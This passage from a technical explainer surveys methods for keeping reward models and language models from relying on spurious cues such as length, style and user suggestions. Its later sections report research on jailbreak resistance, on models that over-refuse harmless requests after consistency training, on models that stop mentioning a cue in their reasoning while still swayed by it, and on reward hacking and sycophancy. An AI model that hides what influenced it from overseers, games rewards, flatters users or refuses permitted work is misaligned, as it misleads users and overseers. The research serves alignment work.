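The weight on length falls from 0.16 to 0.10, and the weight on accuracy rises from 0.41 to 0.44. A response that is one unit less accurate now has to be 4.3 units longer to score higher, up from 2.6. If better answers became shorter in use, as in the earlier case, the average margin would fall by 0.16 instead of 0.25.

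The weight on accuracy rises even though ties contain no information about accuracy. Accurate answers tended to be longer, so the weight on length had captured part of the effect of accuracy. As the weight on length shrinks, the weight on accuracy grows to compensate. If length weren't an input at all, the weight on accuracy would be 0.5. Moya and colleagues found the same effect in a linear model with five core features and five cues. As they added ties, the core weights moved about 80% of the way towards the values the model learned without the cues as inputs.

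Solving the equations for the weight on length shows what controls it:

$$\tilde\theta^\star_{s,\text{mix}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\alpha\,(\mu_s - \rho\mu_c)}{\alpha(1-\rho^2) + (1-\alpha)\sigma^2}$$

The bracket in the numerator is the lead in length that accuracy doesn't explain, which is 0.1 here. The $\sigma^2$ in the denominator is the average squared difference in length among the ties. Adding more ties, or ties that differ more in length, makes the weight smaller. With $\sigma^2 = 5$, it would fall to 0.04. The weight doesn't reach zero because the strict pairs still push it up.

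### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 6.2 of Moya and colleagues extends this result to many features. Its first part states that

$$\sqrt{\tilde\theta_{s,\text{mix}}^{\star\top}\,\Sigma_{ss}^{\text{mix}}\,\tilde\theta_{s,\text{mix}}^{\star}} \;\le\; \sqrt{\tilde\theta_{s}^{\star\top}\,\Sigma_{ss}\,\tilde\theta_{s}^{\star}}$$

where $\Sigma_{ss}$ and $\Sigma_{ss}^{\text{mix}}$ hold the second moments of the cues in the strict data and in the mixed data. Each side measures how much the cues typically contribute to the gap between two scores. Tie training makes this contribution smaller, or at worst leaves it unchanged.

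The second part concerns changes in how the cues relate to quality. For a single cue, a given change does no more harm after tie training than before. For several cues, the guarantee is only that the harm can't exceed the worst that a change of the same size could have done to the model trained on strict pairs alone. The third part adds the estimation error from limited data.

The theorem assumes that margins are small enough for the straight-line approximation, that features and weights stay within limits, and that the training data varies in the directions that matter in use. It also assumes that the two responses in a tie have identical core features. Mean bias and correlation leakage together produce a net pull towards the cues, and the theorem's stability condition requires that mixing in ties does not strengthen that pull. This condition always holds with one cue, as the formula above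 implies, but Moya and colleagues have to assume it when there are several.

Adding ties can raise the weight on a particular cue even when every assumption holds. Suppose winners lead by an average of 0.1 in both length and headings, the product of the two differences averages 0.8, and neither difference varies with accuracy. Training on strict pairs alone gives each cue a weight of 0.056. If ties that differ only in length make up 25% of the data, the weight on length falls to 0.029, but the weight on headings rises to 0.077 because headings can still predict the winner. The two cues' combined contribution on the strict pairs falls by only about 4%. In their follow-up, Moya and colleagues find that a single tie can increase a model's overall reliance on cues, depending on how the tie's contrast aligns with the other features.

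### Tests on a neural network and a language model

The neural network's accuracy stayed at about 25% when the cues reversed, however many strict pairs it was trained on. Moya and colleagues made each tie by pairing an example with a copy that had the same core features but cues of the opposite sign. When ties made up 25% of the training data, accuracy with reversed cues rose to about 70%, with no loss of accuracy on data like the training set. Ties made little visible difference in small training sets, where errors from the limited sample were the larger problem.

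Adding ties reduced the network's use of the cues but did not eliminate it. With strict pairs alone, the network's accuracy was about 70 percentage points higher when the cues agreed with quality than when they opposed it. With ties, the gap was about 45 points.

For the language model that chose between hotels, the researchers made ties by pairing hotels with nearly equal utility. They gave one hotel the best value of every irrelevant detail, such as building age and lobby size, gave the other the worst, and picked the winner at random. They also tried ties with little contrast, in which the irrelevant details followed utility and so hardly differed between the two hotels. The table shows how often the model chose the better hotel. Ties made up 30% of the training data in every row but the first.

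| Training data | Cues track quality, as in training | Cues unrelated to quality | Cues reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With low-contrast ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties, about a quarter of them high-contrast | 89% | 83% | 83% |
| With high-contrast ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Oddly, the model trained on high-contrast ties did better with reversed cues than with unrelated ones. A small remaining weight on the cues would explain this. When the cues exactly reverse quality, two hotels' cues differ only as much as their quality does, so a small weight rarely changes the ranking. Unrelated cues can differ greatly between two hotels of similar quality, and then even a small weight can decide the choice.

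The models trained on ties had more data than the baseline, since the researchers added the ties to the same 5,000 strict pairs. Two results suggest that the extra data does not account for the gain. Adding more strict pairs did not improve the neural network. With reversed cues, the model trained on high-contrast ties also scored 10 points higher than the one trained on low-contrast ties, although both had the same amount of data.

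The second result is the stronger evidence because it comes from the same experiment. But low-contrast ties alone raised accuracy with reversed cues by 13 points, more than half of the total gain. Moya and colleagues think the random labels and small differences in utility acted as a weak regulariser. A run with about 2,000 more strict pairs about hotels would have measured how much of the gain came from longer training. A program that knew every hotel's utility selected the ties, so the experiment doesn't test whether people can recognise them.

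### Why counterexample pairs can overshoot

A counterexample pair pushes harder against a cue than a tie does, because its label always opposes the cue. It also keeps pushing after the cue's weight reaches zero, because the loss on a strict pair keeps falling as its margin grows.

To show the effect in the two-feature example, we use the same linear approximation to compare the earlier ties with counterexample pairs whose winner leads by 0.5 in accuracy and trails by 1 in length.

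| Share of added pairs | Weight on length with ties | Weight on length with counterexample pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| 25% | 0.10 | −0.17 |

At 10%, the counterexample pairs almost exactly cancel the bias, but at 25% the model penalises length about as much as it used to reward it. A developer therefore has to find the right share for each cue, and has to know the cue to look for the pairs. Several newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested gave long answers lower scores, although the cause may have been different. With ties, too high a share doesn't reverse the bias, but it leaves fewer strict pairs to teach the model what quality is.

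Counterexample pairs also teach the model about quality, because one response is better than the other. In the example, the weight on accuracy rises to 0.68 at the 25% share, compared with 0.44 for ties. These pairs are valuable when a developer can find them and measure the cue well enough to notice an overshoot.

### Why not pick the slightly better response?

If a cue is correlated with quality, random labels on near-ties separate the two more cleanly than strict labels from annotators who are asked which response is slightly better. This is because the slightly better response will also tend to have slightly more of the cue. Strict labels seem to waste less information, since two responses are seldom exactly equal, but the closer the responses are in quality, the less a model can learn about quality from the label.

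A more serious problem is that a cue is most likely to sway the judge in close calls. Suppose a judge unknowingly counts each extra unit of length as worth 0.2 units of accuracy, and one response is a unit shorter than the other. If the shorter response is a full unit more accurate, the judge still picks it. If it is only 0.1 units more accurate, the judge picks the longer one.

In the example, the equally accurate pairs differ by one unit in length and make up 25% of the data. With random labels on these pairs, the weights are 0.44 for accuracy and 0.10 for length. If a judge labels them instead and always picks the longer response, the weights become 0.23 and 0.45, so length counts for almost twice as much as accuracy. In this example, adding the pairs increases the weight on length if the judge picks the longer response more than about 58% of the time. The models that Bharadwaj and colleagues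 tested ranked padded answers higher 60.1% of the time.

Chen and colleagues found that training on near-ties with a nominal winner can make a model worse. They had the translation model BLOOMZ-mt-7b produce 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. The best and worst translations of a sentence formed a clear pair. The two with the closest scores formed a tied pair, in which the higher-scoring one still counted as the winner. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO training made the translations worse at nearly every distance from the reference model. A test with summaries of online posts gave the same result. These findings are consistent with the common practice of discarding pairs with similar responses, as the developers of Llama 3 did.

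The result doesn't contradict the case for tie training, because the labels were not random and the pairs did not target a cue. The researchers also measured quality on ordinary test data, where a cue can remain useful. But the result is a warning that adding near-ties can reduce performance. Near-ties made up half of the training pairs in the Chinese-to-English and French-to-English tests.

### Loss functions with a third outcome

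Another option is to label a pair a tie instead of inventing a winner. Chen and colleagues do this by replacing the Bradley-Terry model in DPO with one of two statistical models that allow ties.

The Rao-Kupper model, from 1967, assumes that a judge can't perceive a difference below some threshold $\tau$ and then declares a tie. With $m$ for the margin of the first response over the second,

$$P(\text{first wins}) = \sigma(m-\tau), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 1 - \sigma(m-\tau) - \sigma(-m-\tau)$$

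The Davidson model, from 1970, instead makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities:

$$P(\text{first wins}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}+2\nu e^{-m/2}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu e^{-m/2}}{1+e^{-m}+2\nu e^{-m/2}}$$

The constant $\nu$ controls how common ties are. Chen and colleagues chose $\tau = \log 3$ and $\nu = 1$ so that equally good responses tie half the time. At a margin of 2, the Rao-Kupper model gives a 71% chance of a win and a 25% chance of a tie, while the Davidson model gives 53% and 39%.

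Training raises the probability of the recorded outcome, so a tie pushes the margin towards zero under either model, as random labels do in ordinary DPO. At a margin of 2, the strength of this push is 0.67 for Rao-Kupper, 0.38 for random labels and 0.23 for Davidson, and all three fall to zero at a margin of zero. Either model's loss could therefore replace random labels in tie training. An explicit tie never pushes the margin away from zero, whereas a single random label per tie may do so, and the effects of random labels balance out only over many ties.

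With the new losses, the tied pairs no longer harmed performance. The models did about as well as those trained by DPO on clear pairs alone, and they stayed closer to the reference model. On new pairs of tied translations, the DPO model's margins averaged 0.7 but had a standard deviation of 13.2, so it strongly favoured one of two nearly equal translations, in no consistent direction. The standard deviation fell to 1.3 with the Rao-Kupper loss and to 2.0 with the Davidson loss. In the version published a year later, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) also report improvements over DPO in mathematical reasoning.

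These experiments show that a model can learn from ties without getting worse at its task, but none of them measured reliance on a cue. Whether a model learns from ties to ignore length depends on whether the tied responses differ in length.

### What an annotator may mean by a tie

A person who marks two responses as tied may mean that they are equally good in every respect. The theorem covers this case, since the responses then differ only in the cues.

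The person may also mean that the responses have strengths that offset each other, such as one being more accurate and the other clearer. Moya and colleagues define a tie as a pair with equal utility, which includes such cases, but their theorem requires the core features to match one by one. An offsetting tie still correctly indicates how much the person values accuracy relative to clarity. A model that weighted both correctly and ignored length would score the two responses equally. But if the more accurate response was also longer, so would a model that undervalued accuracy and made up the difference by rewarding length. A set of offsetting ties can rule out the second model only if the cues vary independently of the strengths being traded.

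Finally, the person may be unable to tell which response is better, as the Rao-Kupper model supposes. If the hidden difference is small, a random label does little harm. Moya and colleagues tested near-ties in which the core features varied much less than the cues, and the weight on the cues still fell almost as their linear theory predicted. But if the hidden difference is large, the random label trains the model to disregard a core feature. In the two-feature example, suppose the tied responses also differ in accuracy, with an average squared difference of 0.5 that is unrelated to length. The weight on accuracy then falls to 0.36 instead of rising to 0.44, and the weight on length falls only to 0.14.

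Two medical answers that differ only in one dosage might look like a tie to an annotator who doesn't check the dosage. Training on that pair as a tie would teach the model to treat the right and wrong dosages as equally good. An annotation form with separate options for "equally good" and "can't tell" would let developers keep the ties and leave out the pairs that annotators couldn't judge.

### When the cue has swayed the judge

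An annotator influenced by a cue will also misjudge which responses are equal. A judge who treats each unit of length as worth 0.2 units of accuracy will call two responses a tie when the longer one is less accurate by 0.2 units for each extra unit of length. Training on these ties with random labels pushes the model towards scoring the two responses equally. This reproduces the judge's bias instead of removing it, because equal scores require the weight on length to be 0.2 times the weight on accuracy.

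Ties from this biased judge still help, though less than perfect ties would. In the example, the model trained on strict pairs alone gave length 38% as much weight as accuracy. Adding 25% of ties from the biased judge lowers the figure to 31%, compared with 23% for perfect ties. The biased ties help because the model started out more biased than the judge. They would do harm if the judge were more biased than the model.

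The random label also makes the judge's task easier. The judge only has to recognise that two responses are about equally good, not choose between them, so a slight preference for length can't make every longer response win. Developers can also take more care over ties than over ordinary comparisons. If the strict labels come from quick judgements and the ties come from experts who check the facts, tie training moves the model from the quick judgements towards the experts' judgements. It can't correct a mistake that the experts also make. If a flattering falsehood and an honest correction seem equally good to them, they will label the pair a tie, and the model will learn that the truth of the answer doesn't matter.

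## Can generated examples replace human judgements of what is irrelevant?

Ties and counterexample pairs are slow to collect if an annotator has to judge each one, but software can produce them in bulk once someone has set a rule for what may change between two examples. A mistake in the rule does more damage than a misjudged tie because it affects every example made from the rule, so it matters who wrote the rule and what they knew.

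Bharadwaj and colleagues wrote their judgement of what is irrelevant as a list of cues. They measured the bias towards length by using a language model to pad answers. They also fine-tuned preference models on contrastive pairs generated in a similar way, which reduced the biases but did not eliminate them. This kind of fine-tuning addresses only the cues on the list, and several later methods are designed to work without one.

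### Borrowing answers from other prompts

Tianqi Liu and colleagues proposed robust reward model training (RRM) in 2024. It builds new comparisons from answers already in the preference data. An answer written for the prompt is labelled better than one borrowed from another prompt, and two borrowed answers are labelled a tie. If someone asks for a bread recipe, a long essay on the French Revolution and a short note on tyre pressure are equally useless, so they tie despite their difference in length.

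The implicit rule is that a feature is irrelevant if an answer still has it when paired with a different prompt. This works well for length and heavy formatting. It misses agreement with the user, because an answer that endorses one person's false belief no longer agrees with the user when paired with another person's question. The rule can also wrongly treat fluency and harmlessness as irrelevant, since an answer keeps those features too.

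### Writing answers that differ in one quality

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, combine borrowed answers with newly written ones. Their method, Crome, has four steps:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments, lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factuality and relevance.
2. It rewrites an existing answer to be better or worse in one of these qualities, with as few other changes as possible. The better version becomes the winner of a strict pair.
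3. Software places pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, under an unrelated question and labels them as ties.
4. An ordinary reward model scores the new pairs, and the researchers keep those on which it is wrong or unsure.

Training then minimises a preference loss on the strict pairs plus a tie loss on the neutral ones:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{\text{strict}} \log\sigma(\Delta) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{\text{ties}} \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\right]$$

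Here $\Delta$ is the margin and $\lambda$, which the researchers set to 1, is the weight on ties. The second term is the same loss that Moya and colleagues get from random labels. (The published formula has an extra minus sign in front of it, which would reward large margins, but the accompanying text describes the version above.)

Rewriting an answer to change one feature can also change another, and using the same pair twice solves this problem. Suppose the language model makes an answer one unit more accurate but also one unit longer. In the model with two features, the strict pair requires only that $w_a + w_l > 0$, which a model could satisfy by rewarding length alone. Under an unrelated question, the difference in accuracy stops mattering but the difference in length remains, so the tie requires $w_l = 0$. Together, the two constraints require $w_a > 0$, so the model must reward accuracy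 and ignore length. A neural network has more freedom than this linear model, and could learn to ignore length only when an answer is off topic.

Srivastava and colleagues tested the method on RewardBench, a set of comparisons about chat, safety and reasoning in which the better answer is known. All the models learned from the same preference dataset, UltraFeedback. Some compared the two answers directly, and others scored each answer separately.

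| Reward model | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, reads both answers | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B, scores each answer | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, scores each answer | 72.7% | 78.2% | 80.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B, reads both answers | 53.8% | 66.2% | 70.7% |

Most of Crome's advantage over RRM came from the safety and reasoning questions. On the harder chat questions, Crome did worse than RRM with the second and third models in the table. RRM raised the second model's safety score from 69.3% to 73.1% but lowered the first model's from 77.5% to 74.7%, so borrowed answers may sometimes make a model less sensitive to a quality that should count.

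RewardBench measures accuracy rather than invariance. A closer test is reWordBench, which changes the wording of prompts and answers without changing their meaning, for example by paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text. The Gemma-2-9B model that read both answers did better with Crome on 21 of the 23 kinds of change. But these changes, which should not matter, still left its accuracy 19.8% lower than on RewardBench, only slightly better than the 21.5% drop with RRM, the simpler method.

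### How much depends on the model that writes the pairs

Srivastava and colleagues present Crome's main advantage as not requiring a list of spurious cues. It does require a list of qualities, which a language model supplies. They repeated the Gemma-2-9B experiment with a weaker model, Gemma-3-27B, as the writer, and the gain over ordinary training fell from 6.6 percentage points to 4.5. About two thirds of the gain remained, which suggests that much of it comes from the method's structure, but the writer model's judgements matter too.

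The researchers also compared ways of making ties. In one, the language model paraphrased an answer. In another, it rewrote the worse answer to match the content of the better one while keeping the worse answer's style. Both methods depend on the model producing an answer of equal quality, but its rewriting can drop a qualification or introduce a mistake. Placing answers under an unrelated question requires no rewriting and gave the best results on RewardBench, while the content-matching rewrites did best on reWordBench. Adding any of these kinds of tie gave better results than training with strict pairs alone.

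A theoretical analysis in the same paper explains why it may be unnecessary to name the cues. If a rewrite changes exactly one quality, every cue has the same value in both answers and cancels. In an idealised model with $k$ qualities, $\ell$ cues and $m$ rewritten pairs, one part of the estimation error grows in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(k+\ell)}{m}}$$

Going from 100 features to 10,000 makes this term only about 41% larger. However, the analysis assumes that changing a quality never changes a cue. This assumption fails in practice because a clearer explanation, for example, is often longer, which is partly why the method includes ties.

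### Penalising a list of shortcuts

In PRISM, the designer names the cues and the training loss discourages the reward model from using them. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, measured length by counting characters and lexical diversity by dividing the number of distinct words by the total. GPT-4o rated features that are harder to count, such as sycophancy, on a scale from 0 to 10. No new answers are necessary, because the method works on the existing strict pairs:

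$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum \log\sigma\big(\Delta - \lambda_1 K\big) + \lambda_2 \sum_j \mathrm{corr}(r, \Phi_j)^2$$

$K$ measures how similar the two responses are in the listed cues. It is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they differ greatly. Subtracting it increases the training push from pairs in which the cues cannot explain the choice. The effect is small at the published settings, where $\lambda_1$ never exceeds 0.1 and the push from a pair with zero margin increases by at most about 5%. The last term penalises any correlation between the reward $r$ and a cue $\Phi_j$ within a batch of responses.

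With Llama-3 8B, PRISM scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 84.7% for an ordinary reward model trained on the same dataset. On a second benchmark, RM-Bench, PRISM's rewards barely correlated with length, tone or sycophancy, whereas an ordinary model's rewards correlated strongly with length.

Zero correlation is not the same as invariance, though. Suppose accuracy and length have a correlation of 0.6 across responses, because accurate answers tend to be longer. A reward that depends only on accuracy is invariant to length, but it will have a correlation of 0.6 with length. To bring that correlation to zero, the model would have to subtract 0.6 points for every unit of length. Enforcing the penalty strictly would therefore create a bias against long answers.

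RM-Bench also gives a more direct measure of reliance on style. In its easy comparisons, the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and in its hard ones, the wrong answer does. PRISM scored 90.6% on the easy comparisons and 46.9% on the hard ones, which is below chance. Its average of 71.0% was the best of the models listed, but the 44-point gap between easy and hard comparisons shows that it still relied on style.

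The list needs checking, because GPT-4o rated creativity and helpfulness as possible shortcuts, and most people would consider those good qualities. Penalising a reward for correlating with helpfulness works against the purpose of the reward model, and nothing in the formula would reveal the mistake.

### Separating cues from qualities without new examples

CausalRM, introduced by Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, divides a reward model's internal summary of a response into two parts, $z^c$ and $z^{nc}$, without using a list or new pairs. The reward depends only on $z^c$. An adversary network is trained to predict people's choices from $z^{nc}$, while the encoder that produces the two parts is trained to make this as hard as possible. Another network has to reconstruct the original summary from both parts together,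 so the encoder can't simply discard information. A penalty limits how much information $z^c$ can hold.

CausalRM uses the labels to divide features between $z^c$ and $z^{nc}$. If length predicts people's choices in the training data, the preference loss favours keeping length in $z^c$, and the adversary removes it from $z^{nc}$. The method therefore separates predictive features from unpredictive ones, which may not be the same as separating core features from cues. Lin and colleagues proved that inputs and labels alone can't distinguish core features from cues, and the only other information CausalRM has about the difference is what the pretrained network already contains.

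CausalRM nevertheless did well in a test with a planted cue. The researchers added the words "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of winning answers and 20% of losing ones in a dialogue dataset. They then tested reward models trained on this data on pairs in which winners and losers were equally likely to begin with the phrase. An ordinary reward model was 11.4 points less accurate than when trained on the original data, while CausalRM was 1.7 points less accurate.

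A rule that picked the answer with the phrase, and guessed when both or neither had it, would have been right for 80% of the training pairs. The phrase was a strong predictor, and nothing obvious in the objective would keep it out of $z^c$, because the limit on information should remove weak predictors first. The result is encouraging but unexplained, so it is hard to predict which other cues the method would remove.

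On tests from outside the training distribution, CausalRM averaged 85.6% for mathematics and 62.3% for dialogue, compared with 83.0% and 59.7% for an ordinary reward model. A language model trained against CausalRM solved 89.6% of the out-of-distribution mathematics problems, compared with 83.1% for one trained against the ordinary reward model.

### Matching the answer to a clean prompt

A cue can also be in the prompt. A user may write "I like answer A, but what do you think?" before a multiple-choice question, or put a request for dangerous instructions inside a story. A developer can write such additions once and attach them to thousands of prompts. Consistency training then teaches the model to behave the same with and without the addition.

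The simplest version is bias-augmented consistency training, which James Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024. The model first answers the clean prompt $x$. With that answer $y$ as the target, training minimises

$$-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid \tilde{x})$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the same prompt with the cue. Nobody has to write or grade an answer, and the target is never out of date because the current model produced it.

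Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared this with a version that matches internal activations, the numbers that a network computes on the way to its output. With $h_{t,l}$ for the activations at word position $t$ and layer $l$, activation consistency training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\left[\left\lVert h_{\theta,t,l}(\tilde{x}) - h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x)\right\rVert^2\right]$$

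where $\theta_0$ denotes the original model. The average covers only the words that the two prompts share at the end, because matching every position made training unstable.

They also tried DPO, with the model's answer to the clean prompt as the winner and its answer to the cued prompt as the loser. The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was trained separately for sycophancy and jailbreaks. (A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals.) Each of the last two columns shows the average of two benchmarks. The harmless requests are ones that look harmful.

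| Training | Picks the user's wrong answer | Jailbreaks that succeed | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0% | 57.5% | 93.8% |
| Matching outputs | 10.8% | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Matching activations | 13.3% | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| DPO | 27.0% | 5.8% | 73.8% |

Matching outputs nearly eliminated successful jailbreaks, but the model also refused about a quarter of the harmless requests. This over-refusal is partly due to how the researchers chose among training runs, and they expect that adding examples of harmless requests would reduce it. Still, the training examples contained only prompts the model should refuse, so they did not show when a suspicious-looking request is acceptable.

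Sycophancy fell more in models that started out more sycophantic. Gemma 3 27B picked the user's wrong answer 32.2% of the time before training, 20.5% after matching outputs and 19.9% after matching activations. DPO was the best method for the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, but nearly doubled the rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash, possibly because Gemini already resisted the suggestion most of the time. Many of its pairs would then have contained two equally good answers, with one labelled as preferred only because of the prompt that produced it.

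### Training on the model's own answers to cued prompts

When the target answers are fixed in advance, a model can learn to imitate their wording without learning to resist the cue. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, instead let the model answer the cued prompt itself throughout training. A frozen copy of the original model reads the clean prompt and scores that answer word by word. The training signal for word $y_t$ is

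$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \tilde{x}) - \log \pi_{\theta_0}(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

If the user suggests C and the model gives "C" a probability of 0.8, while the frozen copy gives it 0.1, then $\delta_t$ is about 2.1 and training makes "C" less likely. If the two probabilities are equal, $\delta_t$ is zero.

On-policy training lowered the rate of picking the user's wrong answer from 15.4% to 8.1%, averaged over three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. Training on fixed answers lowered it to 11.2%. The on-policy method also did less damage to other abilities. On three general benchmarks, gpt-oss-20b lost between 15 and 35 points after training against sycophancy on fixed answers, but at most about 7 points after on-policy training.

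Han and colleagues then trained a separate model to invent jailbreaks against each defended model. The on-policy version resisted about 99% of these attacks. It is unclear how much better this is than training on fixed answers, because the paper gives that baseline's success rate as 87% in the abstract and about 95% in the results. The researchers also did not compare their method with DPO or other preference training.

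### When a model stops mentioning the cue

A clean prompt contains no cue, so the model's answer to it never mentions one. Training the model to reproduce that answer therefore discourages sentences such as "the user seems to favour B", whether or not the user's opinion still affects the choice. This matters because developers read a model's written reasoning to find out what influenced its answer.

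In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested for this with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B. They trained the models with one cue, a plausible argument for a wrong answer. They then tested them on very difficult multiple-choice questions with that cue and five others, including a user's hint and a wrong answer planted earlier in the conversation. They counted how often the response referred to the cue in cases where adding it had switched the model to the answer the cue favoured.

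After the models learned to match whole responses, they mentioned the cue much less often, both for the cue used in training and on average for the other five. In a control run with matching pairs of clean prompts, the rate stayed close to its original level, so the decline came from pairing cued prompts with clean answers rather than from fine-tuning in general.

Chance could distort this measurement. The researchers sampled one answer with the cue and one without, so some switches were accidental, and a model has no reason to mention a cue that didn't affect its answer. If training made the cue less influential, a larger share of the remaining switches would be accidental. But this can't explain the result for GPT-OSS-20B, whose average rate of switching on the five new cues did not fall significantly, while its mentions of them fell substantially. The cues apparently influenced the model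 about as much as before, but it was less likely to mention them.

### Matching rates instead of responses

To avoid this side effect, Imran and colleagues match only how often the model gives the cued answer. For each question, the model produces 128 responses to the prompt with the cue and 128 to the clean one. Let $p$ be the share of responses to the cued prompt that choose the cued answer, $p_{\text{ref}}$ the share for the clean prompt, and $T$ equal 1 if a particular response chooses that answer and 0 if not. Each response to the cued prompt then earns the reward

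$$r = -(p - p_{\text{ref}})(T - p)$$

Suppose the model picks the cued answer 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it. A response that picks the cued answer gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and any other response gets 0.35 × 0.4 = +0.14. Reinforcement learning then makes the cued answer less common. Once the two rates are equal, every response gets zero reward. The reward depends only on the final answer, so the model can mention the cue in its reasoning without penalty.

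Both methods significantly reduced switching on the training cue, and matching whole responses reduced it more. On the five new cues, the two methods did equally well with Llama, but only rate matching significantly reduced switching with GPT-OSS-20B. Matching whole responses made that model more likely to stick to a wrong answer planted earlier in the conversation.

Rate matching did not significantly reduce mentions of any new cue, and for GPT-OSS-20B it increased them on average. However, the same model mentioned the training cue significantly less often, so rewarding only the final answer evidently does not fully prevent training from reducing mentions of a cue. If responses that discuss the cue also tend to follow it, penalising responses for following the cue also discourages discussing it.

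The method needed 64 questions to reduce switching significantly, while matching whole responses needed at least 2,000. Those 64 questions required 16,384 generated responses, so the method needs fewer prompts but not less computing time. It also doesn't need a clean prompt, because a developer can take several versions of a question, each with some form of the cue, and pull all their rates towards the average.

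### When the model's own answer is a poor standard

Consistency training uses the model's existing behaviour as the standard. For the jailbreak data, Irpan and colleagues kept only the cases in which the model refused the plain request but complied with the disguised one, because otherwise they could have trained it to be consistently unsafe. People also chose the clean prompts and designed the cues. People therefore still decide what is irrelevant, but they do so through a few templates and a filter instead of thousands of labels.

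In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven kinds of consistency training on models that already had flaws. They created 108 deliberately flawed models from seven base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Two of the training methods used clean and cued prompts. The other five trained a model on its own answers after selecting or revising them, for example by keeping the most confident of three.

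The training usually reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits loopholes in how others assess its work. But it usually made sycophancy worse, reducing it in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method. These models had learned from examples in which they confirmed users' correct answers, and they went on to confirm incorrect ones too. Unlike them, the ordinary chat models in the other experiments usually answered well without the cue.

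Africa and Mani prove that selecting the highest-scoring of several answers makes a fault more common if higher-scoring answers are more likely to have it, and less common if they are less likely to. A model that is confident when it agrees with the user will therefore select its own sycophantic answers as training data.

Their experiments also included a spurious cue of the kind found in Waterbirds. Models learned to rate restaurant reviews from data in which mentions of "ambiance" correlated with particular scores, and were then tested on data that reversed the correlation. Consistency training had almost no systematic effect on the models' reliance on this cue. A model that associates the word with a score can apply that association consistently to every version of a review.

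## How do preference training and group-robust training compare on the same problem?

Researchers have mostly tested group-robust training on labelled images and preference training on pairs of responses. To compare the two methods, a developer could turn Waterbirds into a set of preference pairs in either of two ways.

One way is to compare two labels for the same image, so that "waterbird" beats "landbird" for a photograph of a gull. Let $f_{\text{water}}$ and $f_{\text{land}}$ be the scores that a classifier gives the two labels. If $\beta$ is 1 and the reference model finds both labels equally likely, the DPO loss for the gull is

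$$-\log\sigma\big(f_{\text{water}}(x) - f_{\text{land}}(x)\big)$$

This is exactly the loss used to train an ordinary two-class classifier. Preference training of this kind gives the model no information beyond the labels, so the model will rely on the background for the same reasons the classifier does.

The other way is to compare two images and ask which better fits the label "waterbird". Pairing each of the 1,113 waterbirds in the training set with each of the 3,682 landbirds gives about 4.1 million strict pairs:

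| Strict pair | Share of pairs | Winner's lead in water background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water beats landbird on land | 90.2% | 1 |
| Waterbird beats landbird on the same background | 9.5% | 0 |
| Waterbird on land beats landbird on water | 0.25% | −1 |

The last row contains the 10,304 counterexample pairs, but they all come from the same 240 exceptional images. A tie would pair two pictures of the same bird on different backgrounds, since both fit the label equally well. Waterbirds has no such pairs, so someone would have to make them by pasting a bird onto a second background.

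### What each method changes in the data

In the linear model of Moya and colleagues, the first training step gives each feature weight in proportion to the winners' average lead. Here winners lead by 1 in the bird and by 0.90 in the background, so the background immediately gets 90% as much weight as the bird. A network that could read every bird perfectly would eventually drop the background, because the bird explains every comparison. Suppose instead that the network sees the background clearly but can classify only about 84% of the birds from the bird alone. (The two kinds of bird are one unit apart, and each reading has a standard deviation of 0.5.) The linear formula then gives these weights, in units of $2/\beta$:

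| Training pairs | Average lead in background | Weight on bird | Weight on background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.82 |
| All four groups balanced | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 25% counterexample pairs added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| 50% counterexample pairs added | −0.05 | 0.67 | −0.02 |
| 75% counterexample pairs added | −0.53 | 0.59 | −0.22 |
| 25% ties added | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
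| 50% ties added | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| 75% ties added | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.09 |

The percentages are shares of the final mix. Balancing puts each kind of bird on each background equally often, so the background no longer predicts the label and gets no weight. Counterexample pairs counteract the correlation between background and label, and once they exceed about 47% of the mix, the model starts to prefer land backgrounds for waterbirds. Ties leave the correlation in the strict pairs but penalise any weight on the background, so the weight shrinks towards zero without changing sign.

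On this calculation, a developer who has group labels for a dataset like Waterbirds should just balance the groups, since that removes the cue's weight entirely and doesn't require tuning the share of extra pairs.

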